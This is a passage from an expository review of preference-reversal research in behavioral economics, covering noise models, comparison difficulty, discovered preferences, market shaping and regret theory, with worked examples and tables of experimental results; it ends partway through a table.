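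The same reversal rates can also arise when choice is noisier than pricing. Suppose the bet is worth $11 to her, and the noise has a standard deviation of $4 in choice and $1 in pricing. She takes the sure $10 40% of the time and prices the bet below $10 16% of the time. She again makes 34% standard and 10% nonstandard reversals, but now because she often chooses against her own preference for the bet. This second case may be more realistic. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate from recent experiments that choices are about twice as variable as prices, which implies noisier choices if preferences are stable.

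Pricing two bets works in essentially the same way as comparing one bet with a sure sum. The person makes an error in each price, and the errors affect which bet she prices higher only through the difference between them.

### What such errors cannot do

Suppose that each error is as likely to be too high as too low. A person who prefers the safe option will then choose it at least half the time and price it higher at least half the time, so she can't usually choose one option and usually put the higher price on the other. If she chooses the safe option 84% of the time, for example, she can price it higher 60% of the time but not 40%.

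This restriction depends on people overshooting about as often as they undershoot. Errors that only average zero are not enough. If the woman whose bet is worth $9 names $11 four times out of five and $1 the fifth time, her average price is correct, but 80% of the time she prices the bet above the sure $10, while mostly choosing the $10. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that if errors only have to average zero, any combination of rates between 0% and 100% is possible. Noise is therefore a testable explanation only if it includes the claim that errors are balanced in this way.

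The model also conflicts with the usual test for stable preferences. Researchers have compared the share of people who choose the safer option with the share who price it higher, and taken a difference as evidence against stability. But if the errors in choosing and pricing are normally distributed with different spreads, the woman will choose the offer and price it higher at the same rate only when it is worth exactly as much to her as the bet, and then both rates are 50%. At any other offer, the two rates should differ even though her preference is stable.

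It is similarly a mistake to expect people who price the bet at exactly the sum on offer to choose each option half the time. Suppose the bet is worth $9 on average across a group, with a standard deviation of $2, and that people's errors are as in the first example. Someone who says $10 has probably overpriced it, since values nearer $9 are more common. The best guess of her true value is $9.20, and people like her take the sure $10 about 65% of the time. Their errors happened to be high, which makes them look as if they habitually overprice the bet.

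### When people differ

Most experiments report percentages for a group, and the majority choice can disagree with the majority price even if each person has only one preference. Suppose half the participants prefer the safe option and always choose it, but set their prices almost at random. The other half prefer the bet and always price it higher, but choose almost at random. Overall, about 75% of the group will choose the safe option, but only about 25% will price it higher.

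How inconsistent a group's answers can be depends on what one assumes about its members. O'Donoghue and colleagues work out which combinations are permitted under several sets of assumptions, each adding to the one before. The percentages in the table follow from their formulas.

| Assumption | Permitted combinations | Share of all combinations | Lowest share pricing the safe option higher, if 75% choose it |
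|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's errors are symmetric | The two shares differ by at most 50 points | 75% | 25% |
| The errors also have the same distributions for everyone | A smaller region between the other two | 67% | 37.5% |
| True values also lie symmetrically around their average | Both shares are above 50%, or both below | 50% | 50% |

The assumptions in the first row allow the mixed group above, which could arise only if the people who like the safe option happened to have noisy prices and those who like the bet happened to have noisy choices. The assumptions in the second row rule out this group, but still allow a majority to choose one option while a majority prices the other higher. Under the assumptions in the third row, the group behaves like a single person with average preferences.

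Most published experiments are consistent even with the third row, allowing for sampling error. This supports stable preferences less than it seems to, because a test that permits half of all possible results is easy to pass.

### Bets that are hard to compare with money

Some economists assume that preferences are stable but not that errors are balanced. Shubatt and Yang argue that people make errors because some options are hard to compare, and that this difficulty biases prices in a predictable direction. Their measure of how easy two options are to compare depends on the difference in the options' values divided by how dissimilar the options are.

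The bets from the beginning of the report illustrate this for someone who cares only about average payoffs. Each bet can be treated as 36 equally likely tickets. The P-bet has 28 tickets worth $10 and eight worth nothing, while a sure $10 is like 36 tickets worth $10 each. If the tickets are matched in order from worst to best, the sure $10 pays $10 more on eight tickets and the same on the rest. Its net advantage and the total of all the differences are both $80, so their ratio is 1, the highest it can be. The sure $10 is clearly better, because there are no losses on some tickets to weigh against gains on others.

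The $-bet has three tickets worth $100 and 33 worth nothing. The sure $10 is better by $10 on 33 tickets, a total of $330, and worse by $90 on three, a total of $270. Its net advantage is $60 and the differences add up to $600, so the ratio of the two is only 0.1. The sure $10 is worth more on average, but to see this a person has to compare two large advantages that are nearly equal.

In a direct choice, this difficulty makes people err more often, but they still pick the better option more than half the time. It affects prices differently. Shubatt and Yang model pricing with a price list, in which a person chooses between the bet and each of a series of sure sums. The sum at which she switches is her price. If she could learn nothing from comparing the bet with the sums, she would have no reason to place it anywhere in particular on the list, and on average she would switch in the middle.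 The easier the comparisons, the closer she gets to her true price.

A list that covers the possible payoffs of the P-bet runs from $0 to $10, so its middle is $5, below the bet's average payoff of $7.78. The list for the $-bet runs from $0 to $100, so its middle is $50, far above the average payoff of $8.33. The pull towards the middle therefore lowers the price of the P-bet slightly and can raise the price of the $-bet a great deal, especially because the $-bet is harder to compare with money. Someone who prefers the P-bet and usually chooses it may then usually price the $-bet higher, a pattern that balanced errors could never produce.

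Both this account and scale compatibility imply that asking for answers in dollars causes the overpricing. Under scale compatibility, the prize gets extra weight because it is also in dollars, whereas under this account the $-bet is hard to compare with sums of money and its price rises because high sums are on the list. Both imply fewer standard reversals when people answer in probabilities. In their version of this task, Shubatt and Yang ask people what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet. Their $-bet pays $23.50 with a 19% chance, so it is now easy to compare with a chance of winning $24, while the other bet, a 94% chance of $4.75, is hard to compare. They report that the aggregate reversals disappear, as they predicted.

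A short price list would separate the two explanations better. If the list for the $-bet in the ticket example stopped at $15, a pull towards the middle would no longer raise the bet's price, but the prize would still be in dollars. The account is also incomplete when there is no list. The students in 1971 named a price themselves, so one has to assume that they had some range of sums in mind.

The theory applies to more than bets. A payment years away is harder to compare with money today than one a month away, so its price should rise for the same reason. Shubatt and Yang also use comparison difficulty to explain why adding an inferior third option can change a choice between two others.

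### A range instead of a number

A person may not have an exact value for a bet. MacCrimmon and Smith (1986) and Butler and Loomes (2007) explored the idea that people have imprecise preferences, so that a range of sums seems about right to them. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes how Butler and Loomes illustrate this with a grid of prizes and chances of winning. Each bet is a point on the grid, and the sure sums lie along the top edge, where the chance of winning is 100%. A cone opens from the bet towards that edge and covers the sums the person might name. The $-bet is further from the edge, so its cone can widen more before reaching it.

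Suppose a woman finds any price from $6 to $9 reasonable for the P-bet and any price from $5 to $15 reasonable for the $-bet. If she picks a number at random from each range, the $-bet gets the higher price 75% of the time. We can infer little from this about which bet she would choose. The pattern should change if people have to answer with a chance of winning some larger prize, because the $-bet is closer to the edge of the grid where those answers lie. In Butler and Loomes's experiment, as reported by Collins and James, standard reversals made up 50% of cases with money prices and nonstandard ones under 1%. When people answered in probabilities, standard reversals fell to 5% and nonstandard ones rose to 18%.

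This account is close to the constructed view because it leaves open whether there is a true value somewhere in the range. If there is one and the woman can't quite locate it, her answers are noisy measurements of it, and averaging many of them would give a better estimate. But perhaps $7 for the $-bet is no more her real price than $12 is. In that case she settles on a number only because someone has asked for one, and the average describes only how she answers. David Krantz's suggestion that people's orderings may be partial fits this second possibility well. Repeated questions alone can't decide between the two possibilities, since both imply answers that scatter over a range.

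### Adding overpricing to noise

Other researchers accept that noise contributes to preference reversals but doubt that it fully explains them. Collins and James had 60 people make choices, set dollar prices, and state the lowest chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange for a sum of cash they owned. The researchers then fitted a model by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people have stable preferences but their choices and prices vary at random.

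When participants gave dollar prices, the model predicted standard reversals in 21% of cases and nonstandard reversals in 20%, but the actual rates were 45% and 3%. When they answered in probabilities, the model's predictions of 23% and 10% were much closer to the actual rates of 17% and 10%. Collins and James conclude that random choice explains the reversals that remain when people answer in probabilities, and that asking for dollars causes the rest. They warn against treating the probability answers as more rational. Those answers agreed better with people's choices, but they also more often valued a bet above another with the same prize and better odds.

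Alós-Ferrer, Granić, Kern and Wagner (2016), in *Preference Reversals: Time and Again*, similarly use noise to explain why reversals occur at all and overpricing of the $-bet to explain why most of them are standard. In their model, people choose according to their true values, but each price contains a random error, and the error for the $-bet is positive on average.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the two bets differ in value by $1 and the random part of the difference between their prices has a standard deviation of $4. Without overpricing, people would reverse 40% of the time whichever bet they chose. If they also overprice the $-bet by $4 on average, they reverse 77% of the time after choosing the P-bet and 11% of the time after choosing the $-bet. These rates are close to the 81% and 10% found for favourable bets in the casino. The match doesn't test the view, since the amounts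 can be picked to fit, but it shows that a modest bias is enough to produce rates like these.

The model also has implications for how long people take to choose, and these were not added to explain reversals. Choices take longer when two options are close in value, and pricing errors are more likely to reverse the order of such options. People should therefore be slower when their choice contradicts their prices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found this for standard reversals in an experiment with 141 students. This result supports the idea that choices and prices have a common source, but a defender of constructed preferences could say that people also hesitate when different strategies favour different bets.

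The two groups of modelers disagree about where the noise is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat choices as nearly noise-free and prices as noisy, while the estimates of O'Donoghue and colleagues suggest the opposite. This matters to anyone using these models to work out what a person truly prefers, because it affects whether to trust the person's choices or their prices when the two conflict.

### Whether the stable preference is found or assumed

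Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists for picturing a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychology that distorts what she says and does. On this picture, her real preferences are the ones she would have without the distortions. They argue that economists have assumed this inner agent exists without showing that it does. People use their ordinary psychology to reach every answer they give, and there may be no single consistent ordering underneath it.

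The assumption is easy to find in the models above. O'Donoghue and colleagues list it as Assumption 0. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value the same pairs of bets on four different scales, and each scale produced a different typical ordering. They acknowledge that either preferences that vary with the scale or biased noise could explain this. They choose biased noise, but the answers don't require that choice. One of the students in 1971 explained that he valued the $-bet differently when he saw it alone. Calling his price an error assumes that seeing a bet alone shouldn't matter.

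The model-builders can reasonably reply that their claims are testable. O'Donoghue and colleagues test whether preferences are stable, and when they add strong assumptions about the errors, they reject stability in most of their data. Shubatt and Yang predict from the bets themselves which prices will be too high and on which scale, and those predictions could also turn out to be wrong. Scientists often accept a hidden quantity because it helps them predict things they could not predict otherwise.

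This answers the charge that the assumption of a stable preference is empty, but not the charge that nobody has shown it to be true. Every test of stability also tests assumptions about noise, so a defender can always blame those when a test fails. If people's prices do move towards the middle of a list, that supports the theory of how prices go wrong more than the claim that there was a correct price. A supporter of constructed preferences could accept that prices move this way and say that it is one of the ways people construct an answer. The objection is most serious when someone wants to overrule a person's choice or price on the grounds that she really wants something else, because a hidden value that is merely useful for prediction does not justify overruling her.

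A more direct test is whether a person's answers in one task predict her answers in another, and the results so far are mixed. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that the values implied by people's choices and by their prices typically have a correlation between 0.31 and 0.42. Noise weakens such correlations, so the underlying preferences must be more closely related than that. Collins and James, however, found no correlation between the risk attitudes they estimated from different procedures, although people who answered erratically in one procedure tended to do so in the others.

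## The view that preferences are discovered through practice

The noise models leave out learning, so they treat a person's tenth answer as being as unreliable as her first. Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether in 1979 to eliminate the reversals, thought practice makes a great difference. His chapter *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) introduced the discovered preference hypothesis, according to which people have a consistent ordering of their options but have to discover it.

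Plott distinguishes three stages. At first, people know little about the task or the consequences of their answers, and they respond on impulse. With repetition, incentives and feedback, including what he calls "sobering and refocusing experiences", their answers settle into a consistent pattern. In the third stage, they also take other people's rationality into account, which matters more in a market than when someone is pricing a bet alone.

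Suppose the woman who chooses the P-bet but asks $12 for the $-bet would really be just as happy with $8. If the random offer is $10, her stated price commits her to refusing it and playing the bet, which pays nothing 33 times out of 36. After a few such rounds she may realise that she would rather have had the $10, and lower her price. On Plott's view, she has then discovered a preference she already had.

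If practice reduces mistakes in both choosing and pricing, both kinds of reversal should become rarer. A fall in standard reversals isn't enough to show that people make fewer mistakes if nonstandard reversals rise by the same amount, because people would then contradict themselves as often as before.

The early evidence was thin. Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003) describes a 1971 experiment by Harold Lindman in which average prices had moved closer to people's choices by the sixth round. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel had participants go through everything twice and play one of their decisions for real in between. Reversals fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Two rounds may be too few, but unless someone specifies in advance how much practice is enough, no failure can count against the hypothesis.

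### Paying for honest answers

The practice Plott has in mind includes playing for money, but the first results on the effect of money were discouraging for his view. Braga reports that in Plott's own experiment with Grether, 56% of P-bet choices conflicted with participants' prices when they received a flat fee, and 70% did when they played for money.

However, this percentage is a poor measure of how often people make mistakes. Suppose everyone makes a mistake 20% of the time in each task. If half the group truly prefers the P-bet, 32% of P-bet choices will conflict with the prices. If only 30% truly prefers it, the figure is 42%, because a larger share of the P-bet choices are mistakes. The rate can therefore rise simply because fewer people prefer the P-bet when the money is real.

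In *Preference Reversals: The Impact of Truth-Revealing Incentives*, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Thomas Rietz (2010) re-analyzed the whole pattern of answers from earlier experiments. They found that incentives to state an honest price changed this pattern but did not eliminate reversals. With such incentives, the answers looked roughly like stable preferences plus random mistakes, while the answers to hypothetical questions did not. This fits the idea that people need a reason to work out what they want before they report it. The support is modest because many reversals remained and models with random mistakes are easy to fit.

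### Charging people for contradictions

Lichtenstein and Slovic only described the money pump to their students, but Chu and Chu (1990) put people through it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) explain in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that participants whose choices and prices disagreed had to make the whole cycle of trades and lose the money. They soon stopped contradicting themselves on those bets and, more interestingly, also avoided contradictions on new pairs of bets.

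Later experiments extended this result. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that the training carried over to imaginary gambles for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007) got similar effects by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples, without taking any of their money.

These are the largest effects of practice on reversals, but people lose money in a money pump because two of their answers disagree, whichever answer is wrong. If the woman prices the P-bet at $7 and the $-bet at $12, she can protect herself by lowering the second price, raising the first, or choosing the $-bet from now on. She can't learn from losing $5 which of these would match what she wants.

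In the experiment by Cherry and his co-authors, people mainly lowered their prices for the $-bets. This is some evidence for discovery, because overpriced $-bets are the main source of reversals in other experiments too. But Cherry and Shogren found that participants also put lower values on unlikely prizes they were offered later, outside the reversal tasks. They may have learned a general rule to ask little for any unlikely prize, and a person who follows that rule could easily ask too little.

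Loomes and colleagues also doubt that this training resembles ordinary life. Outside the laboratory, the people who run transparent money pumps are mostly con artists, and we protect ourselves by ignoring unsolicited offers rather than by making our preferences consistent.

### Prices that follow the market

A repeated auction is closer to everyday trade. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) used a second-price auction, in which the person who asks the least for a bet sells it and receives the second-lowest asking price. As with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, sellers have no reason to overstate what a bet is worth to them.

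In the first round, the usual reversals appeared both in the auction and when people priced bets individually, with or without money at stake. After five rounds of the auction, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and standard reversals were no longer more frequent than nonstandard ones. Five rounds of individual pricing did not have the same effect, so repetition alone can't explain the change, and the market must have contributed to it.

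In a market, everyone can see the price. In 2003, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden suggested that people who aren't sure what something is worth to them use this price as a cue and move their valuations towards it, even though it isn't evidence of their own tastes. They call this shaping.

Suppose five people ask £3, £4, £5, £6 and £7 for a $-bet. The person who asked £3 sells hers for £4. If everyone then moves their ask halfway towards that price, the next asks are £3.50, £4, £4.50, £5 and £5.50. The average ask has fallen from £5 to £4.50, although nobody has learned anything about the bet or about what they want.

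The market price in a second-price selling auction comes from the low end of the asks, so shaping lowers most people's asks. It should lower asks for the $-bet more, because people find a wider range of prices reasonable for that bet. Standard reversals would then become rarer even if people had not discovered their preferences. Loomes and colleagues point out that people in Cox and Grether's auctions did ask for more when earlier market prices had been higher.

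An experiment with coffee mugs gives more direct evidence. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) ran second-price auctions among ten people and found that buyers offered more as the rounds went on, while sellers asked for less. When the auctions instead set the price near the other end of the offers and asks, buyers came to offer less and sellers to ask for more. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, changing the auction rules should not have reversed the direction in which their prices moved.

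Shaping isn't always this strong. List and Shogren found only a small effect in auctions for sandwiches that might carry a food-borne illness, and none when participants had fuller information about what they were buying. This suggests that people rely on the market price most when they have little other information.

### An auction that pulls neither way

Loomes and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment to remove the one-sided pull. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven and set the market price at the median offer or ask. The P-bet gave an 81% chance of £4 and the $-bet a 19% chance of £18. Each student bought and sold both bets in auctions of six rounds, then chose between them once. The table shows how many students reversed their preferences, based on their prices from the first and last rounds.

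| Prices used | Standard reversals | Nonstandard reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 | 59 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 | 53 |

Practice did not make people more consistent. Standard reversals became slightly less common with selling prices, but nonstandard ones nearly doubled.

One might object that the students practised pricing but not choosing. The researchers reply that people who face long series of choices between bets in other experiments tend to become more cautious. More practice at choosing would then have led more students to pick the P-bet, and standard reversals would probably have increased.

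The one clear effect of practice was to bring selling prices closer to buying prices. At first, people asked £1.46 more to sell the $-bet than they offered to buy it, but by the last round this gap had shrunk to £0.53. Among the median traders, whose bids and asks set the market price, the selling price of the $-bet fell from 1.62 to 1.27 times that of the P-bet. For buying prices, the ratio was 1.27 in both the first and last rounds. Selling and buying prices came to imply the same relative value for the two bets, but this was still inconsistent with people's choices.

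Loomes and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Sellers who ask for too much out of bargaining habit can learn from experience that this is against their interest. But a seller who understands the auction can still start from the £18 prize when she prices the $-bet, since she has no reason from the auction to think that this price is too high compared with her price for the P-bet.

They also note that the gaps between individual students' buying and selling prices stayed about as spread out as before, even though the average gap shrank. If each student had been closing in on a value of her own, the gaps should have clustered more tightly around zero.

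### Seeing how the bets turn out

The students in these auctions received feedback on prices but did not see the bets played between rounds. Perhaps people need to experience the bets to find out how much they like them. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer tested something like this in a 2009 paper, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies – and creates new ones*. The bets were played after each round of decisions, and nonstandard reversals became more frequent. People who chose the $-bet over the P-bet came to price it lower, possibly because a loss bothered them more when they owned the bet. This is a problem for the discovered preference hypothesis, because people who are learning their own preferences should not start contradicting them in a new way.

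Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had more success reducing reversals by showing people outcomes before they made any decisions. Their P-bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The $-bet had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Of 77 students, 42 first watched the experimenter draw ten outcomes for each bet and wrote them down. When students chose the P-bet, standard reversals occurred in 7 of 26 cases (27%) among those who had watched the draws and 9 of 16 (56%) among those who had not, excluding ties. Nonstandard reversals were rare in both groups.

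Kim and Hoffman think that people normally exaggerate the small chance of losing $1 on the P-bet, and that watching the draws corrects this. If so, the students learned more about the odds than about their own preferences, but that could still help them report what they want.

Apart from the small numbers, one reason for caution is that students who watched the draws and chose the P-bet asked an average of $5.16 for it, although it never pays more than $4. Confused answers explain some of that high average, since Kim and Hoffman entered a price of $9.99 for anyone who refused high prices and accepted low ones. They report that their general findings hold without the nine students who answered inconsistently. Still, it is hard to regard an average price above the top prize as a value the students had discovered.

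The draws the students saw also depended partly on luck. The $16 prize came up between two and four times in ten draws, depending on the session, and students who saw it more often were more likely to choose the $-bet. A group that saw different draws might have "discovered" a different preference.

### Telling discovery from shaping

A person who becomes more consistent with practice may have discovered a preference ordering they already had or acquired a new one. To tell which, researchers can train people in settings that differ in ways that shouldn't matter to them. People who already have an ordering should arrive at it whichever setting they practise in, but if practice shapes their preferences, the ordering they form will depend on the prices or outcomes they happened to see.

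The mug auctions are evidence against discovery on this test, because the auction rule determined which way people's prices moved. The convergence of buying and selling prices in the 2007 experiment is only weak evidence for discovery, because two pricing tasks can agree when they share a distortion, such as the extra weight people may give to the prize in both. If people were discovering their preferences, their prices should also have come to agree with their choices, and they did not.

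A stricter experiment would train two groups on the same bets, one in auctions that pull prices down and the other in auctions that pull them up. Both groups would then choose between the bets and price them individually, without seeing a market price. If the discovered preference hypothesis is right, the difference between the groups should disappear. If it remained, more practice might still remove it, but it would be hard to argue that either group had simply discovered what it wanted.

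In an earlier paper, *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he keeps the theory because no alternative explains as much. This is a reasonable defence for an economist who wants to predict market outcomes, since it may be enough that experienced traders behave consistently. The defence is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a particular person preferred before the practice began.

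### How long the results of practice last

Preferences shaped by practice might still be stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that people construct preferences when they are new to something and rely on more settled ones as they gain experience. A first-time parent may not know whether they want a light pushchair or a heavy one, but will know after pushing a heavy one for two years.

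To study the process from the start, the researchers needed something unfamiliar, so they had 84 students listen to unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted towards the student's pay. Some students began by reading about the noises and others by hearing them. A third group chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly the better deal, and a fourth chose between pairs that involved trade-offs, such as more points for a louder noise. All the students then made 45 further choices, listened to the noises they had chosen, and rated the noises.

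The share of choices that conflicted with the final ratings generally fell as the students went on. In the group that first heard the noises, it fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing hard trade-offs stabilised preferences fastest, although the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of conflicts. The students who had started with easy choices felt surest of their preferences and those who had started with hard ones felt least sure, so confidence is a poor guide to how settled a preference is.

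In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices from sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. Choices conflicted with the ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second, while random choices would conflict about two thirds of the time. The drop does not necessarily show learning, because the later choices were closer in time to the ratings and would match them better even if preferences were only drifting.

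Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this settling down from acquiring a taste. Many people dislike bitter beer at first and come to prefer it after years of drinking lighter kinds. It would be strange to say that they had preferred it since their first sip, so experience can produce a firm and lasting preference that the person did not have before.

Other changes fade quickly. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a 35-minute commute, on a scale from −5 to 5. The students then chose between two imaginary job offers. One paid $1,400 a year more and had better holidays, while the other had a private office and a shorter commute. The students rated the features again immediately after choosing and a week later.

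Before the students saw the offers, their ratings favoured the job they would later choose by an average of 0.41 points. The gap rose to 0.95 when they decided, as they came to think more highly of what their chosen job offered and less of what it lacked. A week later the gap was 0.10, not significantly different from where it began. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings returned to about their original level within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups, but not in the group that had picked the better-paid job in the first pair.

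Simon and colleagues point out that these shifts strengthened the students' existing preferences rather than reversing them. The return to the earlier ratings suggests that something more durable lay beneath the temporary change, which gives some support to the view that preferences are stable. However, the decisions were imaginary, and the questions at the moment of choice named the job, so some students may have rated its cubicle more favorably because of the salary that came with it.

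The results on fading also raise the question of whether the effects of training last. Kim and Hoffman's sessions lasted 30 minutes and those of Loomes and colleagues about an hour, so neither experiment can show whether people would give the same prices a week later. If prices moved back toward their earlier levels, the training would have changed people's answers temporarily without teaching them much about what they want.

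## Whether choice and pricing disagree by more than noise can explain

When a participant chooses the P-bet and then puts a higher price on the $-bet, random error is one possible explanation. Researchers have also proposed three systematic explanations. Her preferences may be intransitive. Her prices may be sensible responses to how the experimenter pays her, rather than certainty equivalents. Or she may rank the bets differently when choosing than when pricing, which would violate procedure invariance. All three could produce the same pair of answers, so counting reversals is not enough to tell them apart.

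### Regret and circular preferences

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1983 that regret could explain the reversals. In their theory, people compare what an option pays with what they would have received from the option they turned down, and large differences count disproportionately. People who choose this way can have circular preferences without making any mistake.

Here is a made-up example with three equally likely tickets:

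| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $-bet | $18 | $0 | $0 |
| Sure sum | $7 | $7 | $7 |

Suppose the woman compares two options ticket by ticket and squares each difference, so that a $10 difference counts four times as much as a $5 one. The $-bet beats the P-bet by $8 on ticket 1 (64 points) and loses to it by $10 on ticket 2 (100 points), so she chooses the P-bet. Against the sure $7, the $-bet is $11 better on ticket 1 (121 points) and $7 worse on the other two (98 points), so she chooses the $-bet. The P-bet is $3 better than the sure sum on two tickets (18 points) and $7 worse on the third (49 points), so she takes the money:

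P-bet ≻ $-bet ≻ $7 ≻ P-bet

Her honest prices would be about $5.86 for the P-bet and $7.46 for the $-bet. She would therefore make a standard reversal even if she set prices in exactly the same way as she chose between the bets.

Regret depends on chance, because people can only regret missing a prize if the draw might have gone differently. As Shubatt and Yang point out, explanations of this kind don't apply to similar reversals with delayed payments. Regret could still be the main cause of reversals between bets, while something else causes those with delayed payments.

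### Prices that suit the payment scheme

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure rewards honest prices only if people satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a chance of A to an equal chance of B, if both leave them with C otherwise. Many people violate it when A is a sure thing, such as a guaranteed $8, because they value the certainty, which is lost once the $8 is only one possible outcome.

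Suppose a woman owns the P-bet, with its 28/36 chance of $10, and is considering whether to ask $8 or $9. Her decision matters only if the random offer falls between the two. If there is a 10% chance of that, she is in effect choosing between a 10% chance of about $8 and a 7.8% chance of $10. Neither is certain, so she may prefer the chance of $10 and ask $9, even though she would rather have $8 for certain than play the bet. Karni and Safra had this kind of case in mind, and Holt made a related argument about experiments that pay participants for one question drawn at random.

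The economist Uzi Segal pointed out in 1988 that people could satisfy the independence axiom and violate the reduction axiom instead. The reduction axiom requires people to care only about the overall probability of each prize, not how many draws determine it. A person who violates it might treat a 10% chance of playing the P-bet differently from a single 7.8% chance of $10.

Some evidence suggests that people choose differently when a choice is part of a larger procedure. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, compared single choices with the same choices made as one row of a price list. O'Donoghue and colleagues report that 77% of people took a sure $3 over an 80% chance of $4 when it was a single choice, but only 55% did so in the list. The difference was smaller, 70% against 62%, when the options were a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance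 of $4. This fits Karni and Safra's argument, since a list can only take away certainty if one of the options was certain to begin with.

In their 1990 paper *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided the problem by using prices only to rank the bets. They picked a pair of bets at random, then randomly decided whether the participant would play the bet she had chosen or the one she had priced higher. Nobody made her an offer for either bet, so the exact prices didn't matter.

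A person who violates the independence axiom might still want to hedge by favouring a different bet in each task. But she would have no reason to choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher rather than the other way round, so the two kinds of reversal should be about equally common. In the experiment, 45% of the pairs of answers were standard reversals and only 4% were nonstandard. The payment scheme may affect prices in other experiments, but it can't be the main reason for a difference this large.

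### A sure sum between the two prices

The same experiment also let the researchers distinguish circular preferences from a failure of procedure invariance. Besides choosing between the P-bet and the $-bet, participants chose between each bet and a sure sum X, which had been set in advance. The researchers could then classify a standard reversal whenever X lay between the two prices.

Take the woman who chooses the P-bet but prices it at $7 and the $-bet at $12, and let X be $10. Going by her prices, she should choose the $-bet over $10 and $10 over the P-bet. If she does, her prices agree with her choices, and it is the three choices that form a circle. If she takes the $10 instead of the $-bet, her price for that bet is too high to match her choice. Likewise, her price for the P-bet is too low if she turns down the $10 to play it. The researchers classified 620 reversals in this way:

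| $-bet or X | P-bet or X | Diagnosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | X | Circular preferences | 10.0% |
| X | X | Overpricing of the $-bet | 65.5% |
| $-bet | P-bet | Underpricing of the P-bet | 6.1% |
| X | P-bet | Both overpricing of the $-bet and underpricing of the P-bet | 18.4% |

In 90% of the reversals, at least one price conflicted with a choice between the same bet and a sure sum. People overpriced the $-bet in 84% of all reversals. A regret theorist would have expected most cases to fall in the first row.

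The researchers caution that "overpricing" does not mean the price is the wrong answer, since the woman may instead have undervalued the bet when choosing. Her three choices fit a single ranking, though they could have formed a circle. This does not favour them over her prices, because two prices always put the bets in some order and so could not have contradicted each other.

The diagnosis also makes no allowance for mistaken answers. Shubatt and Yang's participants sometimes changed their choices when they faced the same gambles again. If people make mistakes independently and equally often each time, the rates of change imply an error rate of about 9% to 18% per choice. A woman who really prefers X to both bets will then sometimes choose the $-bet over X by mistake and appear to have circular preferences. Such mistakes could account for the whole 10%. Mistakes could also hide some real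 circles, but error rates of this size could not make circles look rare if most people who reversed had them.

Errors in the prices can affect the other rows of the table. Suppose the P-bet is worth $8 to a woman and the $-bet $7, and she always chooses between them accordingly but makes random errors when setting prices. If X is $9, she prefers it to either bet, so every reversal the researchers can classify counts as overpricing of the $-bet. If X is $6, she prefers either bet to the $6, so every such reversal counts as underpricing of the P-bet. The diagnosis depends on X even though she sets her prices in the same way. The 65.5% is therefore good evidence against circular preferences as the main cause, but weaker evidence that prices are biased.

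In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for error by assuming that a person may choose differently on different occasions. Her preferences are then circular if she picks the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over some sum of money, and that sum over the P-bet, each more than half the time. Loomes and Pogrebna concluded that circular choices are not the main cause of the reversals. They found a lot of regularity within choice tasks and within valuation tasks, but the two kinds of task seemed to involve very different ways of thinking, even in a setting designed to make them as similar as possible.

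Noise alone doesn't explain why people would be fairly consistent within both choice and pricing but still contradict themselves between the two. People could still have stable preferences, but only if at least one of the tasks distorts them in a systematic way.

### Seven hundred experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues checked how many published results a stable preference with balanced errors could produce. Their first collection contains 323 earlier experiments, of which 314 are standard comparisons of P-bets and $-bets from a meta-analysis by Lu (2026), which a research assistant checked against the original papers. The other nine compare a single choice with the same choice in a price list. The second has 424 experiments from two recent projects by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. O'Donoghue and his co-author Charles Sprenger had worked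 on both projects, which addressed other questions.

People chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. By the usual test of whether the two shares are equal, the difference was statistically significant in 67% and 55%. The researchers then tested whether each result lay outside the range that stable preferences permit, under the three sets of assumptions from their model, which become stricter down the table:

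| Assumptions | Earlier experiments: outside the range | Earlier experiments: significantly outside | Newer experiments: outside the range | Newer experiments: significantly outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's errors are balanced | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Errors also follow the same distributions for everyone | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.5% |
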